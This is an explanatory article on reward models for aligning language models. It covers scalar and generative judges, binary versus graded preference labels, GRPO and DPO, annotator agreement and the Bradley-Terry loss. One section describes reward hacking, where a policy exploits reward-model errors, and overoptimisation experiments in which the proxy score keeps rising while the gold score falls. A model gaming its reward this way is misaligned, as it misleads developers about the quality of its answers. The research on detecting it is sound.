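# Generative and discriminative reward models for aligning language models, and the case for ordinal reward signals

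## What a reward model does and what its builder must decide

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks a language model's answers, so that further training can make the better answers more likely. Developers of chat assistants use reward models for qualities that people recognise but cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or tact. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trying things and receiving rewards, the model being trained is called the policy. Here the policy is a large language model, which writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

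Preference training is usually the third stage of a language model's development. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of documents. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers, mostly written by people. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, argue for adding preference training because good example answers usually cost more to collect than comparisons between existing answers, and because a policy that explores guided by a reward can find answers better than any in its examples.

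### From two answers to a changed policy

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the process with a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer recommends acknowledging the delay politely and drafts a short apology with a new deadline. The other tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it.

Training starts with many such prompts and at least two sampled answers to each. A person or a language model reads the answers and records a preference label, such as the polite reply over the curt one. The developer then trains a reward model on the labels until it tends to score the preferred answers higher, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer beats the other. In repeated rounds, the policy then answers new prompts, the reward model scores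 the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the policy's probability of giving the answers that scored well.

Labelling has usually finished before the policy is trained, so the reward model has to stand in for the labellers' judgment on answers that none of them read. As the policy changes, its answers become less like the labelled ones. Many training recipes therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy's probabilities move far from those of a reference model, typically the policy after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is optional. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left it out in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* because it brought them no improvement.

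### A number or a written verdict

The builder's most visible decision is what the reward model should output. A scalar reward model (also called discriminative, or classifier-style) is a language model whose output layer has been replaced with one that gives a single number. In the usual construction, which Lambert describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the model takes the prompt and answer together, and a small linear layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token. The polite reply might get 2.1 and the curt one −0.4. These numbers have no unit and no zero point. Adding 100 to every score would leave each predicted preference unchanged, so 2.1 on its own does not mean the reply is good. The model also gives no reason for its score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) warn in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that training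 a new output layer for a new task can distort what the model learned in pre-training and make it less reliable on out-of-distribution data, meaning prompts or answers unlike those it was trained on.

A generative judge keeps the language model's ability to write and gives its verdict as text. Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt in which the judge writes a short comparison of two answers and then a letter: A, B, or C for a tie. An answer-only judge gives its verdict at once, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. Judging can be pairwise, as in Lambert's example, or pointwise, with each answer scored alone; Liu and colleagues had their judges give each answer a whole number from 0 to 9. Some judges do both, such as the one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and then ranks them. The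 number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers, so eight answers to one prompt need eight pointwise judgments but 28 comparisons to cover every pair.

Pan and colleagues and *RRC* (2026) both make the usual argument for generative judges, which is that they use language models' existing ability to produce text, while scalar models do not. Pan and colleagues also say that generative judges generalise better. Lambert is less impressed, and reports that they tend to score lower than scalar models on reward-model benchmarks.

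### Better, or much better?

The other decision is what kind of label to use. A binary label records only which answer won. An ordinal label comes from an ordered set of levels with no fixed distance between them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set: negligibly better, slightly better, better and significantly better. A labeller who calls the polite reply "significantly better" expresses a stronger preference than one who calls it "slightly better", but doesn't say how much stronger. A numerical label also records the size of the difference. If the polite reply gets 8 and the curt one 3, the five-point gap means the same as the gap between 7 and 2.

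A label written in digits is numerical only if training treats it as a number. Liu and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with a reward that falls with the square of the error, so a judge that is two points off loses four times as much reward as one that is one point off, anywhere on the scale. This treats the ten levels as evenly spaced. A builder who doubts that the step from 8 to 9 equals the step from 4 to 5 could keep the same labels and use only their order. According to Lambert, the most common practice with graded comparisons uses even less information, keeping which response was preferred and discarding the strength of the preference.

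It is tempting to run the two decisions together and to think of scalar models as the binary option and judges as the graded one. They are separate. Afsharrad and colleagues keep the scalar model and change the labels, adding learned thresholds, which are cut-offs on the score difference that separate one level of preference from the next. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes the other way round. Its model uses a language model's ordinary vocabulary to assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale, and in its basic form it learns from nothing richer than chosen and rejected answers. A further training method adds labels of good, normal or bad. (The paper presents this design as a new type of its own; in Pan and colleagues' classification it sits with the generative models that express a score through token probabilities.)

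| | Binary labels | Ordinal labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Scalar reward model** | One number per answer, fitted so that the winner scores higher: the standard model in Lambert | One number per answer, with learned thresholds between levels of preference: Afsharrad and colleagues |
| **Generative judge** | Probabilities over ratings, fitted only to which answer won: *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, basic form | The same probabilities, fitted also to labels of good, normal and bad: the same paper's extended form |

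The top left and bottom right cells of this table differ in two ways, so if the judge with graded labels performs better, the cause could be the judge, the labels, or both.

### How scores become an update

Whatever the reward model outputs, the training algorithm needs a number for each answer, and what the algorithm does with that number decides how much of the label's information survives. A common choice is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO does without the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group:

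advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the student and the reward model scores them 7, 7, 7 and 8. The average is 7.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each reply's advantage is its score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, which gives about −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the fourth. Every token in a reply receives that reply's advantage. Within a limit on how far one step can move the probabilities, the update makes the fourth reply more likely and the other three less likely, even though each of those three scored 7 out of 9.

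Now suppose all four replies score 7. Each score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this prompt. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) describes, to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same would happen if all four had scored 9, or 1. Such groups are common when rewards are coarse. For rewards that only mark answers right or wrong, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) gives the probability of a unanimous group, in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the policy's chance of success and G is the number of answers. With an even chance of success and four answers, one group in eight is unanimous. Real problems are often much too easy or much too hard, which makes unanimous groups more common. Across 215,608 mathematics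 problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick put their share at 44% for groups of eight.

When a group contains only two distinct scores, GRPO's division by the standard deviation discards the size of the gap between them. The fourth reply's advantage would still have been 1.73 if it had scored 7.1 or 70. With three or more distinct scores, the spacing does affect the advantages. Scores of 6, 7, 7 and 8 give advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. If the worst score drops from 6 to 2, the advantages become −1.71, +0.43, +0.43 and +0.85, so the two middling replies are now reinforced because another reply scored much worse. The ranking is the same in both cases, so this change is justified only if the sizes of the gaps between scores are meaningful, as they are on a numerical scale but not on an ordinal one.

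Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This leaves advantages of −0.25 and +0.75 in the first example, so the reward's scale affects them again. DAPO, another variant, discards groups in which every response gets the same reward and samples more prompts to replace them. Even dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation would change the example's advantages to −0.5 and +1.5.

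Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model or fresh sampling. Zeng and colleagues derive it from the penalised objective described earlier. Every reward has a best policy under that objective, and the difference in reward between two answers can be computed from how much more probable each answer is under that policy than under the reference model. The developer can therefore replace the scores in the Bradley-Terry loss with these probability ratios and train the policy directly on the labelled pairs, making the polite reply more probable relative to the curt one. The drawback, as Pan and colleagues point out, is that the pairs stay fixed as the policy changes.

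### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A policy trained against a reward model will learn to exploit the model's errors. Gaining reward this way, rather than by answering better, is called reward hacking. For example, if the labels happened to favour apologies, the student's assistant may learn to apologise at length in every email for things the student did not do.

Detecting reward hacking requires a second judgement of the policy's answers, and human judgements are expensive at the scale of a training experiment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. This gold evaluator labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion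 parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the small models and used the gold evaluator to track the results. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. That divergence indicates reward hacking, which would have looked like steady progress without the gold evaluator.

This design is still in use. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold evaluator is a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, both to label the training data for their judges and to grade the finished policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. Because the same evaluator supplies the labels and the final grades, any shortfall must come from the judge or the policy training, not from a disagreement over what counts as good.

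A gold evaluator is itself a model, though, and is less reliable than its name suggests. The one in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) agreed with labels derived from human votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, and those were the original stories, from before any policy optimisation. Some of Liu and colleagues' policies later got undeservedly high scores from the gold evaluator too. These experiments are good evidence of how a weaker reward model fails relative to a stronger one, but weaker evidence of what people would have thought of the answers.

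### Where a program can check the answer

A builder can avoid a reward model's errors by using a program instead to compare a mathematical result with the known answer or run a piece of code against its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends making the task checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run and has fewer flaws for the policy to exploit. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek took this approach with its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), its developers rejected neural reward models because of the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training.

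No program can check whether an email to a professor is tactful, and training on checkable tasks does not make up for the lack of such a check. In *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model several times, using 5,000 prompts each time and varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Scores on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with mathematics prompts and a rule-based checker, and to 79.2% with chat prompts and a scalar reward model. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation, the model trained with the checker won 29.9% of its comparisons and the one trained with the reward model won 61.2%. The prompts account for much of that gap, since training with the reward model on mathematics prompts gave a win rate of only 34.3%. A language model also judges the AlpacaEval comparisons, so part of the gain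 could come from learning what such judges prefer. Longer or more heavily formatted answers do not fully explain the gain, because a similar gap remained on a second benchmark that corrects for length and formatting.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls tasks semi-verifiable if they fall between those that can be checked and those that can't. For these tasks, a judge checks the answer against a list of criteria, such as whether an email apologises and whether it names a new date, and a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. DeepSeek later made a similar division in training *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), using rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, it replaced scalar reward models with a generative judge guided by written criteria. The judge is the policy itself, which DeepSeek trains to evaluate answers as well as write them.

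## Collecting graded preference labels

An annotator who compares two answers can choose one, or choose one and grade how strongly they prefer it, and may be allowed to call a tie. Annotators can instead judge each answer by itself, giving it a rating from 1 to 5 or a coarse quality tag.

The best-documented public example of graded comparisons is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), which uses a scale from −3 to +3. Negative labels favor the first answer and positive labels favor the second, with 1, 2 and 3 in either direction meaning slightly better, better and much better. Annotators can reject both answers as invalid, but the scale has no zero because the designers wanted to stop annotators from using ties to avoid a choice. The guidelines tell annotators who see no other difference to prefer the shorter answer, so some "slightly better" labels reflect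 only length.

The same annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so the two formats can be compared on the same pairs. The difference in ratings has a 0.90 correlation with the graded preference, but ratings miss small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, the annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also report that preferences computed from ratings were comparatively poor data for training Bradley-Terry models, so a builder who wants comparisons should ask for them directly.

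Another weakness of ratings is that people differ in what they call a 4. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) shows that when each user's cut-offs between ratings are unknown, ranking a set of items takes more ratings than comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake. A graded comparison avoids only part of this problem, because each annotator still has to decide where "slightly better" ends and "better" begins.

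### How well annotators agree

Published agreement figures depend heavily on which data the collectors removed before computing them. For HelpSteer2, three to five people labelled each pair, and the collectors measured agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels, which is moderate. The collectors then kept the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pair if those three still spanned more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

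Removing disagreements always raises agreement, so only the first figure describes how well people agree. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents the successor dataset, which has 40,476 pairs and uses the same scale. Its kappas, also calculated after filtering, range from 0.857 for multilingual prompts to 0.897 for code.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish disagreements about direction from disagreements about strength. Suppose one annotator calls answer A slightly better and another calls answer B slightly better. Kappa penalises them no more than two annotators who both prefer A but call it slightly better and much better. Only the first disagreement matters for training on binary labels.

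*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the unfiltered labels and examined direction separately. In MultiPref, one of its datasets, four people judged each of 10,000 pairs and could choose a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where it was calculated from differences between ratings. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even without counting pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference.

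When Zhang and colleagues examined a sample of these disagreements by hand, the most common cause was how long or detailed the answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones. Errors in an answer played a part in 14% and 24%, respectively. Most of the disagreements were not mistakes, and hiring more annotators would measure this kind of disagreement more precisely without removing it.

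Strong preferences ought to be more reliable than slight ones. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one annotator's label wherever the others agreed on direction. The hidden label pointed the same way 96.35% of the time when the others' average strength was between 1 and 1.5, and every time when it was higher.

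The dataset's filter guarantees the perfect score, so the score is less impressive than it looks. The three labels kept for each pair can span at most two points. A dissenting −1 can therefore appear with two labels of 1, but not with a 1 and a 2. Any pair with stronger labels and a dissenting one had already been removed.

A better test is to ask the same person twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own past ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side in 34 of the 46 comparisons they had first labelled "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had labelled "slightly better" (58.6%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few comparisons it could easily be due to chance. Even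 among the strong preferences, about a quarter failed to repeat. The researchers responded by using only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which left 291 of the 673 pairs on which people had expressed a preference.

### Three meanings of "much better"

A strength label could describe the size of the quality gap, the annotator's certainty, or the share of people who would agree. These often go together, but not always. Suppose two draft emails to the professor both apologise and propose the same new date, but one opens with "Dear Professor" and the other with "Hi" and a first name. An annotator is sure the formal greeting is better, but thinks it hardly matters because either email would get the extension. She also knows that about half of her fellow students would choose the informal one. She should answer "slightly better" if strength means the size of the gap, "much better"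 if it means certainty, and "tie" if it means the share of people who would agree.

The HelpSteer guidelines grade preferences mainly by the size of the gap between two responses. They reserve "much better" for cases such as a correct answer against an incorrect one. But "slightly better" also covers differences that are "minor or a matter of personal preference", and people disagree on matters of personal preference. The HelpSteer3 version adds numbers, with "slightly better" for a helpfulness gap of 0–1 points, "better" for 1–2 and "much better" for 2 or more, so a gap of exactly one or two points fits two levels.

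Annotators do not seem to rate the strength of a preference by how many people would share it. Zhang and colleagues found annotators with significant preferences for opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs (for HelpSteer2, they counted a rating difference of two or more as significant). If annotators used a significant preference to predict that nearly everyone would agree, at least one of them would have been badly wrong on each of these pairs.

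It is also hard to separate the meanings after the fact. Khorasani and colleagues write the chance that someone prefers answer 1 as

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ((r₁ − r₂) / q)

where r₁ and r₂ are the answers' true rewards, q is the amount of noise in judgments on that prompt, and σ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry model. Doubling both the reward gap and the noise leaves the probability unchanged. Their audit therefore cannot distinguish a large gap in quality from a gap that is merely large relative to the noise.

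### The case for finer labels

In the main theoretical argument for graded labels, the strength of a preference means the share of people who would agree with it. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) opens with an example of wasted data, in which Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, then merged the top two for training and discarded the lower two.

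Let z* be the share of the population that prefers answer 1. A label Z is a number between 0 and 1. Binary labels use only 0 and 1, a tie adds 0.5, and a five-level scale could use 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The only assumption is that labels are right on average, whatever the scale:

E[Z | prompt, answer 1, answer 2] = z*

Liu, Pan and colleagues call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a competition in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but their average was 1,197 pounds, one pound less than the ox weighed.

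Finer labels would make each individual label less noisy. Suppose that 80% of people prefer answer 1. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. With a tie available, the label could be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. On the five-level scale, it could be 0.75 with probability 0.8 and 1 with probability 0.2. All three labels average 0.8, but their variances are 0.16, 0.06 and 0.01.

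The theorem generalises this. A label Z counts as finer than Z′ if Z′ behaves like Z with extra random noise that averages out to zero, or in symbols E[Z′ | Z] = Z. For the usual training losses, it follows that

Rad(oracle) ≤ Rad(graded) ≤ Rad(binary)

where "oracle" means labels equal to z* itself. Rad stands for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit pure noise in a dataset of a given size. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that performance on the training data will carry over to new data. This is a statement about a bound, so it does not say how much accuracy a builder would gain, or promise any gain at all.

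Liu, Pan and colleagues measured the gain with simulated labels. They used a 27-billion-parameter reward model to score about 80,000 pairs and converted each score difference into a value of z*. They then drew binary, three-level and five-level labels that satisfied the assumption, and trained two small reward models on each kind of label. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public test used as out-of-distribution data.

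| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five-level | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three-level | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On familiar data, the number of label levels made almost no difference. On RewardBench, nearly all of the practical gain from finer labels came from adding a tie option, which raised both models' scores by about 3.5 points. Going from three levels to five added 0.8 points for one model and almost nothing for the other.

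Even this probably overstates what a builder would gain, because each binary label came from a single simulated voter. When 80% of people prefer one answer, a single voter disagrees with the majority 20% of the time, while a majority vote of three would be wrong only about 10% of the time. A team that already collects three votes per pair therefore has less noise to remove.

A second experiment held the training set at 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every answer the same score. Replacing a quarter, half or three quarters of the pairs with ties slightly raised both models' accuracy on the original dataset. Results on RewardBench were mixed. Gemma went from 83.2% without ties to 84.9% with a quarter, then fell to 82.4% with three quarters. Llama did worse with half and better with three quarters.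 Ties may therefore not be especially informative in themselves. The gain in the first experiment more likely arose because a tie option keeps the model from learning an arbitrary preference on every close pair.

The weak point is the assumption that the average label equals z*. This assumption is mild for a binary choice, because it holds by definition if annotators are a random sample of the population and each reports their own preference. It can fail for graded labels. For example, if two emails are identical except that one has a typo, everyone prefers the clean one, so z* is 1. But if everyone sensibly calls it "slightly better", and that level counts as 0.75, the average label is 0.75, a bias that the graded scale introduces and a binary choice would avoid.

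Liu, Pan and colleagues propose making the scale consistent by telling annotators in the guidelines that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer the answer. Annotators would then have to predict other people's preferences rather than report their own. The experiments did not test whether they can do this, because a reward model supplied all the labels.

### What comparisons leave out

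Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that more or cleaner comparisons would not be enough. Their theorem states that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always find the policy its developer would most prefer. By "ordinal" they mean binary labels, not graded levels such as "slightly better".

The proof needs only two policies and two prompts. Suppose policy A gives the better answer to a question about a medicine, and policy B writes the better email to a professor. Two developers agree on both judgments but give them different weight.

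| | Medicine question | Email | Better policy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | A better by 5 | B better by 1 | A |
| Second developer | A better by 1 | B better by 5 | B |
| Comparison that either would record | A wins | B wins | Cannot tell |

Both developers would produce the same dataset. An algorithm given that dataset must return the same policy to both, and that policy will be wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons does not help, because the developers agree on every comparison.

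The argument depends on training having to choose between whole policies. If it could combine A's medical answer with B's email, comparisons would be enough. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that training makes trade-offs. They tracked 100 held-out examples while training a policy with DPO, and by the end the loss had risen on 27% of them, although the average loss had fallen.

The Bradley-Terry model estimates the gap between two answers from how often people choose each one, but this frequency doesn't reliably show how much the difference matters. Almost everyone would choose an email without a typo over the same email with one, and almost everyone would choose safe medical advice over dangerous advice, even though much more is at stake in the medical case.

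The problem is worse when the aim is to serve many people rather than one developer, because a majority with a slight preference can outvote a minority with a great deal at stake. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), choice probabilities cannot reliably identify the answer that benefits people most overall, even with one prompt and two answers, unless the probabilities increase linearly with the difference in benefit.

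Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is cardinal feedback, which means numerical labels. They asked five labellers how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. The labellers reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Unlike ratings, dollar amounts have meaningful ratios, so $5 is five times as much as $1. But the payments were hypothetical, and a dollar is worth more to some people than to others. The researchers partly correct for this difference between labellers by dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which assumes that the labellers care equally on average. On a small set of shared examples, the labellers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time.

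The most direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that a labeller could say which policy they preferred overall. Fitting to the dollar amounts picked the preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO on the comparisons. The problem described by the theorem therefore does occur in practice, but in this setting comparisons alone were usually enough to pick the preferred policy.

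Results from full training runs are less convincing. On held-out pairs, the policies trained on amounts and on comparisons both favoured the preferred answer about 51% of the time, which is close to chance. When the pairs were weighted by what labellers would pay, the policy trained on amounts scored 56.7% and the one trained on comparisons scored 52.8%. Where answers differed mainly in style, the policy trained on comparisons did better, by 66.7% to 55.6%. This fits the claim that cardinal labels shift effort towards what matters most, but neither policy had learned the labellers' preferences well.

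### Whether strength labels are enough

Collecting strength labels appears to resolve the objection without asking anyone about money. The first developer would label the medicine question "much better" and the email "slightly better", and the second would do the opposite. The datasets would then differ, so the proof would no longer hold. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) makes the related point that even a few bits of information about the size of voters' preferences can improve the outcome of a vote. It models a preference as strong when the gap in benefit exceeds a fixed cut-off shared by all voters.

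Real levels do not have fixed cut-offs across prompts. Under the HelpSteer2 guidelines, "much better" is the right label whenever one answer is correct and the other isn't. A wrong dose and a wrong date in a pub quiz would both get it. The guidelines' own example of "much better" is a list whose markers should have been lower-case letters, although the losing answer also got some biology wrong. If both developers follow these rules, they will give the same labels again, and the proof applies as before. The levels measure how much better an answer is *for that prompt*, and the objection is about how much the prompt matters. (HelpSteer3 avoids some of the starkest cases, because its annotators skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice.)

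Letting the cut-offs vary in the analysis doesn't solve this. Khorasani and colleagues point out that if the spacing between levels can differ freely from prompt to prompt, it can absorb any change in the prompt's scale.

Different groups of annotators may also use the levels differently. In HelpSteer3, labels from the contractor Scale AI cluster around "better" in either direction, while multilingual labels from another contractor, Translated, cluster around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. The second explanation looks more likely, since Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2, whose prompts came from the same source as the multilingual ones and whose labels also cluster around zero. But the labels alone are not enough to determine which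 explanation is right, and pooling the two sets assumes that a 2 means the same in both.

Even perfectly consistent labels give only the order of the levels, not how far apart they are. Suppose policy A is much better on one prompt and policy B is slightly better on two others. A wins if "much better" is worth three times as much as "slightly better", but B wins if it is worth one and a half times as much. Treating the labels as the numbers 1, 2 and 3, from "slightly better" to "much better", would choose A, but only because of an arbitrary numbering.

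Developers who want strength labels to include this information have to ask for it in the annotation instructions. One way is to show every annotator the same reference pairs, taken from both trivial and serious prompts, and ask them to place each new pair among these. Whitfill and Slocum did something similar for part of their dataset, where annotators valued each improvement as a multiple of one reference improvement.

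## Training a scalar reward model

Training a scalar reward model ordinarily uses only the direction of each preference. Each training example consists of a prompt, the preferred (chosen) answer and the other (rejected) answer. The network learns to give the chosen answer the higher score.

### Replacing the output layer

Training starts from an existing language model, often one that already follows instructions. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues got better results from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B than from the version with pre-training only. After reading the last token of an answer, the model has an internal state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1). The original output layer converts this list into a probability for each of about 128,000 possible next tokens. The builder removes that layer and adds a much smaller one:

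score = w · h + b

Here h is the internal state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. These models read from left to right, so only the state at the last token can reflect the whole answer. BERT, an older model that reads in both directions, could use a special classification token instead, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the two constructions as structurally identical. It reports that models in use range from 350 million to 70 billion parameters.

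The same network scores the chosen and rejected answers separately, each with the prompt in front of it. The loss, which training minimizes, depends only on the difference between the two scores. The constant b cancels out of that difference, so comparison data cannot determine it.

Training usually adjusts the whole network as well as the new layer, but it doesn't take long. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model in the equivalent of eight hours on one machine with eight H100 chips. They made one pass through 6,766 pairs, because the model overfit with further passes and its loss on held-out pairs was much higher.

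### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952 and suits any contest between two competitors. It gives each competitor a positive strength u and sets the chance that i beats j to i's share of their combined strength:

P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

A network's output can be negative, so the score r stands for the logarithm of the strength, and u = eʳ. Substituting this and dividing top and bottom by the winner's strength gives

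P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If the labels are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities for each pair. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the problem into one of minimisation. Each pair then contributes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

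*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the model scores the polite reply to the professor at 1.2 and the curt one at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the polite reply is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8), or 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.371, if the annotator preferred the polite reply, and −log 0.31, or 1.171, if the annotator preferred the curt one.

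### Which pairs the model learns from

Differentiating the loss shows how hard each pair pushes on the scores. Write d for the chosen score minus the rejected score. The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the derivative of the loss with respect to d is

−(1 − σ(d))

Training therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, each in proportion to 1 − σ(d), the probability the model assigned to the rejected response being preferred.

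| Score difference d | Predicted chance that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

If the model already scores the preferred response three points higher, the pair has about a tenth of the effect of a pair with equal scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* calls this a form of hard-example mining and says the gradients are largest when the two scores are similar, but they are even larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order.

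The same rule gives more weight to wrong labels. Suppose the model correctly scores one answer three points above another, but the annotator chose the worse one. The gradient with respect to the score difference then has magnitude 0.95 instead of 0.05, so one wrong label on such a pair cancels about twenty right ones.

The push on the scores is only part of the story, because training changes weights, and how far a weight moves also depends on the answers. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that for the new output layer the size of the update is exactly

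(1 − σ(d)) × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

where the second factor is the distance between the two internal states. They derive a similar bound for the rest of the network. Suppose two drafts to the professor are identical except that one gives the wrong deadline. Their internal states will be close together, so the model learns little from the pair even if it has the order wrong. A rude email and a polite one are far apart and produce a large update for the same error.

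Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench, a public test of 2,985 chosen and rejected pairs. The reasoning pairs, where a single mistake often decides which response is chosen, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by its distance and multiplies it by a running average of recent distances. Across two small models and two datasets of 80,000 pairs, NormBT raised average RewardBench accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7 points and reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points. Some other scores fell, including chat accuracy, which dropped from 86.0% to 83.8% in one of the four settings.

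NormBT gives extra weight to pairs of answers that look alike, which makes sense if the difference between them is a real error. If the difference is a matter of taste, the method will amplify labels on which annotators tend to disagree. It is probably a better fit for code and mathematics than for emails.

### What the scores do not mean

Scalar scores have no zero point, and their level can also differ arbitrarily from one prompt to the next. Let c(x) be any number that depends on the prompt x and not on the answer. Adding it to both scores gives

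(r_chosen + c(x)) − (r_rejected + c(x)) = r_chosen − r_rejected

so the loss stays the same. A model that gives the two emails 1.2 and 0.4 and two answers to a medicine question 7.0 and 5.5 fits the labels exactly as well as one that gives the medical answers −3.0 and −4.5. Nothing in the data favours one of these over the other, and the levels that come out depend on the starting model and on how training happens to generalise.

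The scores therefore have no natural pass mark. The best model of Wang, Bukharin and colleagues scored RewardBench answers from −33.5 to 2.65, and an answer that scored −15 was as likely to be a chosen answer as a rejected one. A builder can use such a model to pick the best of ten answers to one prompt, but not to keep every answer above a fixed cut-off. GRPO avoids the problem because subtracting the group average removes the constant.

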